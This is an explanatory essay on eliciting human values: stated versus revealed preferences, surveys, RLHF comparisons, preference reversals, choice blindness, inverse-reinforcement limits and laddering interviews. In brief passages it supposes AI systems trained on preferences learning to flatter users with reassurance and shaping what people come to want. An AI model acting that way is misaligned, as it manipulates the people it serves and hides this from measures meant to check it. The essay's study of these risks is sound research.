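# Eliciting human values and preferences through conversation, and what it takes to automate it

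## Why people are asked about their values, and how

Value elicitation is any procedure for getting people to express what they prefer or care about so that someone else can use the answer. Doctors need such answers when a patient has to choose between treatments, and governments need them when they plan a road or a public health rule. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) need them too, since they can hardly build a system that acts in line with human values without knowing what those values are. One old method is the interview, in which a person asks a question, follows up on the answer and writes down the result. AI systems have begun to conduct such interviews.

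### Preferences, values, and the gap between words and deeds

A woman may say that health matters more to her than anything else, yet stay at home most evenings even though she belongs to a gym.

On any one of those evenings, she prefers the sofa to the treadmill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as "subjective comparative evaluations", so a preference requires a person and at least two things for that person to rank. Health, by contrast, is one of her values. A value is a standard by which a person judges options, and a single value can explain many preferences, about food, working hours or where to live.

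*A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) points out that people order their values by importance and that almost every action bears on several values at once. In Schwartz's example, going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence, but it may also mean less pleasure, independence and excitement. The trade-off among these values guides the action. The woman who skips the gym may therefore still care a great deal about health. An evening at home may serve her family or her need for rest, and nobody has asked her how she ranks those against health on a weekday evening.

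What people say they prefer (their stated preference) may differ from what their choices suggest they prefer (their revealed preference), and the woman's case is an ordinary example. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2018), in *Can financial incentives help people trying to establish new habits?*, studied new gym members who said they planned to come three times a week. Left to themselves, they came about twice in the first week and once a week by the end of the second month. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, pooled 92 studies with 47,548 participants and found a correlation of 0.41 between the intention to exercise and actual exercise. Squaring that figure shows that intentions account for about a sixth of the variation in behaviour.

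### Observing choices

One response to the gap is to ignore what people say. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences through choice alone, without reference to mental states. In the simplest version of the rule, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person finds X at least as good as Y if she picks X from some set of options that also contains Y. This approach is attractive because choosing usually means giving something up, and the chooser cannot change her choice afterwards to make a better impression.

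A person's choices can conflict with one another. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, analysed three years of records on 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members who had chosen a flat monthly fee of over $70 came 4.3 times a month on average. They paid more than $17 per expected visit, though a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. Their choice of contract suggests that they wanted to exercise often, but their attendance suggests that they did not. An adviser, or a machine acting for a member, could not tell from the records alone which of these choices to follow.

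Choices also depend on beliefs. If the woman stays at home because she thinks the treadmill will ruin her knees, the log looks the same as if she did not care about her health. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are preferences revealed?*, therefore distinguish revealed preferences from normative ones, which represent a person's actual interests. They name five conditions that tend to make the two differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose costs and benefits fall at different times. A gym membership can meet most of them. It may renew automatically, a beginner does not yet know whether she will like exercising, and the effort comes years before the benefit.

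Some preferences never show up in behaviour because the person has no chance to choose between the options, so someone has to ask about them.

### Closed survey questions

The cheapest way to ask people about their values is a questionnaire with fixed answers. In the Schwartz Value Survey, respondents rate 56 items, such as social justice, for their importance as guiding principles in their lives. The ratings yield scores on ten broad values, including security, achievement and benevolence. In an older survey by the psychologist Milton Rokeach, people rank two lists of 18 values each. Because everyone answers the same questions, researchers can compare thousands of people, far more than an interviewer could talk to. Schwartz reports that studies in over 65 countries support treating the ten values as distinct.

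However, answers to closed questions depend on the wording and on current concerns. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart devised a short set of questions that sorts people into "materialists" and "post-materialists" according to the goals they pick for their country. When other researchers replaced the goal of fighting rising prices with that of creating more jobs, the number of people in each group changed substantially, in a direction that depended on whether people were more worried about unemployment or inflation at the time. Schwartz also objects that people with different values can pick the same answer. Someone who picks "protecting freedom of speech" is presumably tolerant and open-minded, but might instead belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government.

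Schwartz's remedy is to ask about values in the abstract. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) raises the opposite objection, that people who are asked directly about their values often give incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match what they do in real life. Priorities also shift with context. Someone who generally puts freedom above safety may reverse the order in a pandemic. Both objections seem right, so the designer of a questionnaire has to choose between concrete items, which pick up passing circumstances, and abstract items, which leave out the circumstances in which people act. For example, the woman could truthfully give health the highest rating on an abstract form, and a reader would still not know what she will do on Tuesday.

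### Comparing two AI outputs

AI developers mostly rely on a third kind of evidence. They train a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well which word or piece of a word comes next. The model then writes by producing one piece after another. This training makes it fluent but doesn't determine which of many fluent replies a person would want.

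So developers show people two replies to the same request and ask which is better. In the most common scheme they then fit a second model, a reward model, which assigns each reply a score *r*. They choose the scores so that the probability of a person picking reply A over reply B comes out as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its replies earn high scores, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes variants in which some developers use judgements generated by another language model and some build the preferences into the model directly.

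People often cannot state the rule behind an intuition, but they can still judge a particular case. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) therefore proposes asking people which action or result is better in a large number of cases, then training a system to reproduce their judgments.

A comparison doesn't record why someone chose one reply over another. Suppose the woman tells a chatbot that she has missed the gym again. One reply offers her a training plan, the other tells her not to worry, and she picks the second. She may think rest is more important this month, or she may dislike being lectured. The plan may have been bad. Or she may have wanted comfort and regretted her choice the next morning. The formula above produces the same small difference in score whatever the reason. A system trained on many such picks could become very good at reassuring people without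 anybody having decided that reassurance was what they valued.

This is why many researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want, look for richer evidence. Li summarises the criticism that training on preferences assumes they stand for values, though actual preferences can be superficial or fleeting, and that a dataset of comparisons leaves out the setting in which people formed their preferences. Li also discusses a proposal to record "thick" values, which are described and justified in enough detail for others to judge whether they should guide a system. Comparisons are still useful because they are quick to collect and suit tasks where most people recognise a better answer when they see one. They are weakest where two sensible people, or one person on two different days, would pick differently for reasons that matter.

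### Conversation

An interviewer can ask people why they acted as they did. Liscio and colleagues hold that values are often implicit in actions and that language is an important means of expressing them, so they want evidence of both what people did and how they justify it. They also recommend concrete questions over general ones. For example, "What made you stay in last Tuesday?" is a better opening than "How important is health to you?"

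There is a psychological reason to expect this to work. According to Schwartz (2022), people rarely think about their values during everyday decisions, and become aware of them when an action has conflicting implications for different values. A good interviewer can look for such conflicts. If asked about Tuesday, the woman might say that her daughter was at home. If asked more, she might explain that by health she means not ending up like her father, who had a stroke at sixty, and that she walks to work for that reason and has never cared much about fitness. Then her actions fit what she says she values better than the gym's records suggest. She might also find no explanation that satisfies her, which would be useful to know too.

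A conversation has weaknesses of its own. The answers are still words, so the woman may be telling the interviewer a flattering story, or one that the questions suggested. She may even be forming the preference as she speaks, which psychologists call a constructed preference. Interviews are also slow, and Liscio and colleagues observe that needing a human moderator limits how far such methods can scale. AI interviewers would largely solve these last two problems, but not the others.

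Anyone who combines people's words with their behaviour must decide which takes priority when the two conflict. Liscio and colleagues cite a method that estimates people's values from their survey choices and their written motivations, and gives priority to the motivations. In the gym example, a similar rule would give priority to what the woman says, while an economist who follows Samuelson would give priority to the attendance log. More data would not settle the matter, because the two approaches differ on what the data are for.

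### The case for studying the people who answer

The best-known argument for taking these human difficulties seriously in AI safety is Irving and Askell's 2019 paper. They use "human values" more broadly than it is used here, to mean a person's full set of detailed preferences rather than general goals such as happiness. They argue that if people answered every question about their values reliably, the only uncertainty left would be in the machine learning. But people do not answer reliably, partly because they have biases and their quick answers mostly reflect intuitive judgement. They also lack knowledge that some questions require, such as the law and medicine needed to recognise malpractice. Some questions are too complicated to think through in the time available. And sometimes the right answer depends on a community's customs, so it matters whom one asks and how.

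One way to correct for all this might be to aim for the answer a person would give with full knowledge, unlimited time and no bias. Philosophers call a settled state of this kind reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell take it as a possible definition of alignment but doubt that it is well defined for real people, whose moral judgements come from a messy mix of processes in which reasoning plays only a limited part. Different ways of asking will interact with different biases, and which way gives better answers is an empirical question, so they conclude that the field needs people trained in designing experiments on human judgement. When OpenAI announced the paper, Irving and Askell added that the company was hiring full-time social scientists to do this work.

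Irving and Askell's own proposal concerned debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge. AI systems in 2019 could not sustain an argument in ordinary language, so the two researchers suggested that people play the part of the machines. In one informal trial, two debaters, one of them lying, argued a question in theoretical computer science in front of a layperson. The layperson misunderstood the question and so believed the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In the next trial, Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout. A respondent to a survey or interview can misread a question in the same way, and nobody will find out if the question is on a printed form.

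Language models can now argue and interview in ordinary language, so the practical reason for using human stand-ins has largely gone. Irving and Askell wanted to know which kinds of question people answer well, whether training improves their judgement, and whether groups do better than individuals. These questions remain, and they matter as much for an AI interviewer as for a human one.

### Three tasks, and the parts of an interview

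Liscio and colleagues divide finding out what people value into three tasks. Identification means finding which values are relevant to a decision. For a decision about going to a gym, these might include health, rest, family and money. Estimation means finding how a particular person weighs those values. Aggregation means combining many people's answers, for example when a city decides whether to pay for a public gym. One way to aggregate is to choose the ranking closest to the majority's. Another is to make the largest gap between the chosen ranking and any one person's as small as possible. The two methods may give different results.

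The separation helps when a result looks wrong. If the woman does not recognise herself in an interviewer's summary, the list may lack a value she holds, or the interviewer may have misjudged how she weighs the values on it. A missing value calls for new topics, while a misjudged weight calls for better questions about the old ones. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the scheme does not cover how far a given decision serves a given value. The interviewer would also have to ask the woman whether a half-hour walk counts as looking after her health. What follows is mainly about identification and estimation, because a conversation with one person can contribute to both. Aggregation belongs mostly to the theory of collective choice.

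For an interview to serve these two tasks, the respondent must have something to report, and she may not arrive with her preferences already formed. The interviewer needs a method for getting from a choice to the value behind it, and the skill to know when to leave the script and probe, that is, to ask for detail, a reason or an example. The two also need some rapport, meaning goodwill and attention between them, or the woman will not talk about the evenings she is ashamed of. An AI interviewer has to manage all of this by other means. Any interviewer, human or AI, must also choose each next question, decide when to stop, and turn perhaps an hour of talk into a record that others can use. The remaining questions are how much of that record came from the interviewer, whether it fits what the woman later says and does, and which parts of the work an automated interviewer can already do.

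## Whether people have ready-made preferences to report

Suppose an interviewer asks the woman with the neglected gym membership what a year of good health is worth to her, and she says $5,000. There are three views of what her answer reports. It may be retrieval, meaning she already had such a value in mind and reported it. It may be construction, meaning she produced the figure on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. Or it may be articulation, meaning she cares about her health in a way she has never put into words, and $5,000 is a poor first attempt to express this.

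The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's 1991 paper *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* begins with two real survey questions. In the first, people say whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy these days. In the second, they recall the last time in the past month that they tired easily, and say how much they would have paid to avoid it that one time. Most people can answer the first without much trouble, but hardly anyone has a price ready for the second.

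Fischhoff observed that research fields differ in what they assume people bring to such questions, and arranged these assumptions along a line. At one end, people have an answer to anything a researcher asks. At the other, they have settled preferences only on familiar matters and must derive the rest from a few basic values. In between, they have stable views on parts of an issue and work out the rest. Retrieval belongs at the first end and construction at the other. Articulation fits best in the middle, because on that view something exists before the question but is not yet an answer. A researcher who picks the wrong point on the line will read too much or too little into people's responses.

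Researchers have long assumed by default that people asked for their preferences retrieve ones they already have. *Knowing What You Want* (1988), by Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, calls it "an article of faith" among students of judgement that people have reasonably well-defined opinions, which careful questioning can bring out. On this view, people may still misread their own preferences, so a few badly worded surveys would not refute it. It would be a more serious problem if two sound methods ranked the same options in opposite orders.

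### Preference reversals

Lichtenstein and Slovic found two such methods. They ran one of their experiments on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, with chips worth 25 cents each. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), gives this pair of bets as typical:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips |
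| Long shot | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips |

Both bets return an average of 9 chips, which is (11 × 12 − 1 × 24) / 12 for the safe bet and (2 × 79 − 10 × 5) / 12 for the long shot. Participants first chose the bet they would rather play, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often. But they put the higher price on the long shot about 88% of the time, and 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet also priced the long shot higher.

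Inconsistency of this kind can cost money. Suppose a participant prefers the safe bet but prices it at 9 chips and the long shot at 14. An experimenter can sell her the long shot for 14 chips, let her exchange it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for 9. She has then lost five chips and owns neither bet, and the same trades can be repeated. Slovic notes that some participants did persist in preferring one bet while putting a higher price on the other.

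Choosing and pricing most likely disagree because people approach the two tasks differently. To set a price, they start from the amount they could win, which is already in money, and lower it to allow for the odds and the possible loss. They don't lower it enough, so the 79-chip prize raises the price. The odds count for more when people choose, which requires no number. If this is right, the effect should shrink when the prizes are not money. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky tried prizes such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, and reversals fell from 41% to 24%. In another experiment, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman located the inconsistency by asking people to compare each bet with a fixed sum of cash. Overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two thirds of the reversals. Slovic adds that "overpricing" describes only the direction of the mismatch and does not imply that the choice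 is the true preference.

A second mechanism matters more for questions about values. When people choose, they look for a reason they could defend, so they favour the option that is better on the most important dimension. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life, and 67% of respondents chose the one that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Those numbers imply a choice between the original programmes, and only 4% of the implied choices favoured saving more lives. A government could cite either result as the public's view of what a life is worth.

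Economists tried hard to make reversals disappear. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible flaws in the original work, including that participants might have behaved oddly because psychologists ran it. They corrected for these flaws, and reversals remained common. Others raised the stakes, or made one bet clearly better on average, and still found reversals. Chu and Chu, and Cox and Grether, eventually eliminated them in markets where participants repeated the task, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency.

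The market studies show that people can become consistent about bets after enough costly practice. This limits the finding, but it doesn't show that people in general retrieve existing preferences when asked. Nobody gets such practice in pricing a year of health, and a person trained into consistency may have acquired a preference rather than uncovered one. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992) argue in *Valuing Environmental Resources* that prices represent people's preferences fairly well for groceries, which they buy every week, but less well for cars and houses. For a wilderness or an endangered species, the link between value and money may not exist.

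*Behavioral Decision Research* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1992) reviews the evidence from the standpoint that people construct preferences when they need them, and Slovic borrows its picture of an "adaptive decision maker." When a decision is important and unfamiliar, such as whether to have surgery or change jobs, people simplify it. They may ignore small differences, rely mainly on one dimension, or add a consideration that makes one option look clearly better. Their preferences then depend on time pressure, the wording of the question, and the form in which they have to answer.

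### Mistaken reasons

An interviewer who gets an inconsistent answer can ask the respondent to explain it, but the explanation may be wrong too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a stall where 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it.

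Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot directly observe the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked to explain a judgement, they offer a plausible theory, much as an outsider would. Gregory and colleagues cite a related finding that people judging something with many aspects typically use fewer of them than they say they do.

The stocking experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks objected in 2014 that shoppers probably looked along the row from left to right and favoured the last pair they examined. Position would then have affected the order of inspection, and "this pair seemed better" would be a true report of what the shopper thought. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people know much that an observer doesn't, including what they were paying attention to and what they planned to do. So the woman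 may well be right that she was thinking about her daughter when she stayed home on Tuesday, but a claim that her daughter was the reason would be less reliable.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a more striking failure in 2005. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed at once in only 13% of these rounds, and in at most 26% when the researchers included everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. In the rest, participants explained a choice they had not made, and some cited details found only on the face in front of them, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice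 blindness.

Politeness may explain why some participants didn't report the switch, but probably not most of them. When the researchers described a hypothetical experiment with switched photographs at the end, 84% of those who had reported nothing said they would have spotted the switch. A better objection is that the stakes were low, since few people care which of two strangers they find prettier. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg therefore asked 160 people to rate moral statements on a questionnaire, then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements before discussing the answers. Of these participants, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and many went on to argue for the opposite of what they had marked.

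Choice blindness shows that a person's agreement with a record of her views is weak evidence that the record is right, which is a problem for any interviewer who writes a summary and asks the respondent to approve it. It doesn't prove that the original choice was arbitrary, because a person can have a real preference and later forget how she expressed it. Johansson's group later found that people who had accepted a switched face tended to pick that face when they chose again, so a wrong record can become accurate once a person has accepted it.

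### Values that people have not yet put into words

People have some preferences in mind before they are asked, because parts of their answers stay the same when the question changes. Gregory and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged how serious a loss to society various kinds of death were, from alcohol to nuclear accidents. One group rated each death as a multiple of a $1,000,000 loss, and another as a multiple of a $10,000 loss. The average multiples were almost the same in both groups. The first group rated a death from alcohol at 0.91 times its standard and the second at 0.89, which implies values of about $910,000 and $8,900. The dollar values were therefore useless. But across 34 causes of death, the two groups' multiples had a correlation of 0.94, so people had a firm sense of which deaths were worse.

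The philosopher Charles Taylor describes how such a sense becomes explicit in *What Is Human Agency?* (1985). People judge their desires by worth as well as by strength, he argues. A man who keeps overeating may see his struggle as one between dignity and weakness, or merely as a choice between cake now and comfort later, and he wants different things under each description. Taylor holds that such descriptions are attempts to put into words something that is at first half-formed or confused, and that a new description partly changes what it describes. The description can still be more or less faithful, and people can deceive themselves about it.

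The woman first said that "health matters", then that she didn't want to end up like her father. If she recognises the second statement as what she had meant all along, Taylor's view explains why it feels like a discovery even though she had never thought it in those words.

People may remain inarticulate about some choices however well they are questioned. The philosopher Ruth Chang considers someone choosing between a career in law and one in philosophy who judges neither better. If the two were exactly equal, a small rise in the lawyer's salary should settle the matter, but often it doesn't. Chang concludes that the options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, and argues in later work that people can settle such cases by committing themselves to one option. The philosopher John Broome thinks such cases show only that "better" is a vague word. On either account,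 an interviewer who insists on a ranking will record a more precise preference than the respondent has. AI researchers have begun to notice this philosophy. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which proposes "thick" models of value for AI and institutions, cites both Taylor's essay and *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Practical Reason* (1997), which Chang edited.

In *Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, about 800 family-practice patients rated how important various things would be to them in serious illness. The median rating was 10 out of 10 both for living as long as possible and for being comfortable and suffering as little as possible. The ratings had little connection with the treatment patients said they wanted. Anyone who thinks people retrieve ready-made preferences would have to treat these results as error. It seems more natural to say that the patients' values were unfinished,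 because they held both and had never had to decide between them.

Even leading advocates of the view that people construct their preferences think that something exists beforehand. In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) write that people cannot know what they want in every situation and must build specific preferences from more basic values. The construction and articulation views therefore differ over how far what already exists limits the answer. In the causes-of-death example, it fixed the order but barely limited the price.

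### What behaviour alone leaves open

People's words are unreliable, but even a powerful computer cannot separate their preferences from their errors by watching what they do, unless it makes further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by two hidden parts. One is a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation by how much she wants it. The other is a planner *p*, which turns those scores into actions and contains all her good sense, habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*). For any behaviour and any *R*, some planner produces that behaviour from *R*, so the behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

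Suppose, for example, that the woman stays home every weekday evening and goes to the gym every Saturday. Each row of the table predicts exactly that.

| What she wants | How she decides | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|
| Rest on weekdays, exercise on Saturdays | Picks what she wants most | Leave her alone |
| Exercise on both | Picks what she wants, except when tired | Get her to the gym on weekdays |
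| Exercise on weekdays, rest on Saturdays | Always picks what she wants least | Reverse her whole week |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed routine | It makes no difference |

More data won't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict everything the person will do, and the ambiguity remains.

A preference for simple explanations, known as Occam's razor, does not exclude the third row, even though it looks absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The third row is barely longer than the first because it only adds two minus signs, one on the wants and one on the planner. The fourth is also short. The second row is the one most of the woman's friends would believe, but simplicity counts against it because it needs extra detail about when tiredness misleads her and by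 how much. This last step is less secure than the rest, because Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally, but do not prove, that sensible explanations of real people are complex.

The result does not rule out learning what other people want. People do so all the time and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that they share what the paper calls normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how much harm a wrong assumption does in the usual models of behaviour, most of which treat people as rational apart from random slips. They think it unrealistic to expect a model of human behaviour with no errors, and they cite experiments in which bad models led to large errors about what a person wanted and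 better models led to smaller ones.

An interview avoids the problem only if the interviewer adds assumptions too, because speaking is also behaviour. If the woman says "I meant to go, and I was annoyed with myself afterwards", that favours the second row. But a planner that always acts against her wants could also make her say the opposite of what she feels. The interviewer has to assume that she is mostly sincere and can report at least some of what went on in her mind, that her annoyance marks a mistake rather than a wish to look disciplined, and that the question didn't produce the annoyance. The experiments on reversals, stockings and switched photographs are evidence about when such assumptions fail. They sometimes do, but researchers can study how, so an interviewer is much better off than an observer who has no assumptions to test.

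### Building a whole from partial preferences

Armstrong later proposed a way around the theorem in *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Armstrong locates preferences in people's mental models of the world instead of in their behaviour. Someone going to the cinema may imagine the evening with and without a friend, and prefer it with one. Armstrong calls this a partial preference, since it compares two situations that differ in one respect and ignores the rest of the universe. The plan is to combine many partial preferences into a utility function, a single scoring of all outcomes that an AI could use. Armstrong would elicit these preferences with short hypothetical questions, because a long exchange could create new ones.

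Default rules determine how preferences are combined. Preferences about the world mostly add up, so a strong one can outweigh a weak one. Preferences about what sort of person to be are more fragile, and the rules limit how much each can be sacrificed. People also have preferences about their preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, and these can override the defaults.

Armstrong says that human values are contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and considers only the last a really hard problem. For example, when an elected leader starts to behave like an autocrat, a citizen may have one partial preference for resisting tyrants and another for respecting elections. Both apply, and the citizen has never considered a case quite like this one, so on Armstrong's account the citizen doesn't yet have a preference about it.

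One objection applies whatever rules a designer uses. Once the designer has chosen a model of the person and a method for combining the pieces, there is no "actual preference" left to check the result against. A second designer with different rules would get a different utility function, and no fact about the person would determine which was correct. Armstrong replies that the aim is an adequate result, one that respects as much as possible of what the person prefers and avoids disaster, and that people can recognise a disastrous result without an exact standard. That seems a fair reply for extreme cases, but it helps less with ordinary ones, where one acceptable result might send the woman to the gym and another might leave her on the sofa. The objection is also weaker against the individual pieces than against the combined result. The woman can confirm whether she would like company at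 the cinema tonight, but she may never have considered how much company is worth in units of health.

### What "accurate" can mean

If people answer by retrieving preferences they already have, an interview is accurate when its record matches those preferences. Any influence from the interviewer contaminates the record, and if two methods disagree, at least one of them is faulty. This standard is reasonable for familiar matters, such as groceries or which evenings a person likes to keep free.

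If people construct their preferences as they answer, there is no earlier preference for the answer to match, so accuracy has to be a property of the procedure. Gregory and colleagues want designers of valuation surveys to work as architects, "to build a defensible expression of value", rather than as archaeologists uncovering what is buried. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) call for a "building code" for such work and say the code must depend on the purpose of the elicitation. An interviewer who wants to predict what the woman will do next month should reproduce the hurried way in which she will decide, but one who wants to help her decide well should slow her down and make sure she considers what she would otherwise overlook.

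The builder also shares responsibility for the result. Slovic reports an argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean about doctors who leave a decision to the patient out of respect for autonomy. If the doctor's explanation helps to form the patient's preference, the doctor has taken part in the decision, and must do so consciously and without dominating the patient. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. A system that aims only to satisfy the preferences people express can succeed by shaping what they come to want, and a measure of satisfaction would not show whether it had done so.

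Articulation sets a standard between these two. A record is accurate if it puts the person's concern into words that she finds truer than her first attempt and still accepts after time to reflect. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a system with this aim, in which a language model leads users through a reflective dialogue until they can state how an AI agent should act. Because of choice blindness, a person's agreement with a summary isn't enough to show that it is accurate. An interviewer could offer the woman two summaries, one of them plausible but wrong, and see whether she rejects the wrong one and can explain what is wrong with it.

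## Interview methods that trace choices back to values

People can usually say which of two jobs or two drinks they would take, even if they have never put what they care about into words. An interviewer can start from such a choice and work back to the reasons for it. Market researchers do this by laddering, which means repeatedly asking why something matters. Some clinical psychologists use the repertory grid, a table built from the terms a person uses to make judgements. Decision analysts, who advise people and organisations on hard choices, ask for numbers that show how much each consideration should count.

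### Laddering

Laddering comes from research on psychotherapy. According to *Laddering* in The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology, Dennis Hinkle described the procedure in a 1965 dissertation as a way to reach the abstract ideas that people are least willing to change. Marketing researchers took it up to find out what people want from products, and Reynolds and Gutman (1988) set out the steps in detail in *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation*. In their theory, people choose a product as a means to an end. Its attributes have consequences for the user, and those consequences matter because they serve a value.

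The interviewer first gets the respondent to draw distinctions between options, for example by asking why she prefers her favourite brand to her second favourite. Most people can name ten or twelve distinctions. The interviewer picks a few of these, or takes the ones the respondent rates most important. The respondent says which side of each distinction she prefers. The interviewer then asks "Why is that important to you?" and repeats the question for each answer until the respondent reaches a value or runs out of answers.

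Some distinctions give an interviewer little to ask about. When researchers asked people to compare fast-food restaurants, people said that one sold hamburgers and another chicken. The researchers got more useful answers when they described a situation, such as a mother who has been shopping with her children and wants to stop for lunch on the way home.

One of Reynolds and Gutman's sample interviews concerns someone who likes a wine cooler, a light drink made with wine, after work. The interviewer asks why a satisfying drink is important then, and the respondent is stuck: "Because it is. I just enjoy it." So the interviewer asks what the respondent would drink if there were no coolers. Probably a light beer, but beer is hard to stop drinking, whereas a cooler is filling. And why not go on drinking into the evening? Because the respondent would fall asleep early and miss the chance to talk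 to his wife after the children have gone to bed, and those talks keep their family life going. In a slightly shortened form, the ladder is:

filling → drink less → don't fall asleep → talk to my wife → good family life

The respondent reached the value only after the interviewer stopped asking "why" and changed the question. Reynolds and Gutman list other things to try when a respondent gets stuck, including asking about the last time it happened, asking why friends do the same thing, and staying silent. On sensitive subjects, the interviewer may confide something personal, "typically fabricated", but they call this the most dangerous option. An interview usually takes 60 to 75 minutes. About three quarters of respondents produce two or three ladders, and the rest cannot get beyond one.

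### Combining ladders into a map

A company wants to know about its customers in general, so analysts combine the ladders. They sort the answers into a limited set of codes. For example, "not too drunk" and "don't say dumb things" both become "avoid negatives of alcohol". Then they count how often each code leads to each of the others, and draw a map of the links that came up at least a minimum number of times, usually three to five in a sample of 50 to 60 people.

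Reynolds and Gutman illustrate this with invented data containing one ladder from each of 67 people. Carbonation leads directly to "refreshing" 10 times, "refreshing" to "thirst-quenching" 10 times, "thirst-quenching" to "reward" 14 times, "reward" to "impress others" 11 times, and "impress others" to "belonging" 10 times. With a cut-off of four, all five links appear on the map and form a path from carbonation to "belonging".

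A path can appear on the map even if no single person described all of it. On the same map, a line runs from "crisp" up to "accomplishment", though none of the 67 ladders contains both. This may not matter to an advertiser, since the map is meant to describe a market, but anyone who wants to know what one customer values has to go back to that customer's own ladder.

The map also depends on how the analyst counts links. Kilwinger and van Dam (2021), in *Methodological considerations on the means‐end chain analysis revisited*, reported interviews with 31 Ugandan farmers about where they got their banana plants. The farmers' ladders contained 88 different ideas and 420 direct links, almost half of which came up only once. The researchers drew two maps, each showing roughly an eighth of the links. For the first, they counted every mention of a link, and 60% of the farmers' personal values appeared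 on the map. For the second, they counted each farmer once per link, and only 24% of the values appeared. Both rules are common, and the researchers note that in most published studies, analysts don't state which one they used.

Broad codes can hide disagreement. When the researchers merged "improved cultivar" and "traditional cultivar" into "cultivar type", the map still showed that the type of plant mattered for disease resistance, but no longer showed that farmers disagreed about which type was better. Missing links are also hard to interpret. If one group of farmers links low pesticide use to health and another does not, the second group may care less about health, be unaware of the danger, or consist of organic growers who never think about pesticides.

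### Whether "why" questions force the answers

Repeated "why" questions can wear people out, and the answers may be invented. Veludo-de-Oliveira, Ikeda and Campomar (2006), in *Laddering in the practice of marketing research*, warn that some respondents construct rational arguments for their behaviour to look intelligent, and that others say what they think the interviewer expects because they have no answer. The shoppers who explained their choice between identical stockings did something similar after a single question. A ladder can therefore look complete even if the respondent made up its upper half on the spot. Reynolds and Gutman themselves report that people are poor at recognising which of their distinctions best accounts for their preferences, and whether they judge brands by attributes, consequences or values.

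Another criticism is that laddering asks about the link between goals in only one direction. Someone who says she wants a good salary in order to be independent is never asked whether she wants independence because it would help her earn more. Van Rekom and Wierenga (2002) argue in *Means-End Relations* that laddering pushes people up a hierarchy that may not exist in their minds. They used laddering interviews with 20 Dutch students about future employers to identify the 11 goals that came up most often as ends. Then they sent other students a questionnaire that asked about every pair of goals in both directions, and 136 completed it.

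When a student said that one goal served another, the odds that they also said the reverse were on average about three times as high as when they had not. One student thought that feeling fine helped personal development and that personal development helped one feel fine. If the means really lay below the ends, students who accepted a link should rarely have accepted its reverse. Students varied a good deal, and about a third leaned towards one-way links. Van Rekom and Wierenga found the same overall tendency among employees of a software company, and concluded that such goals form a network.

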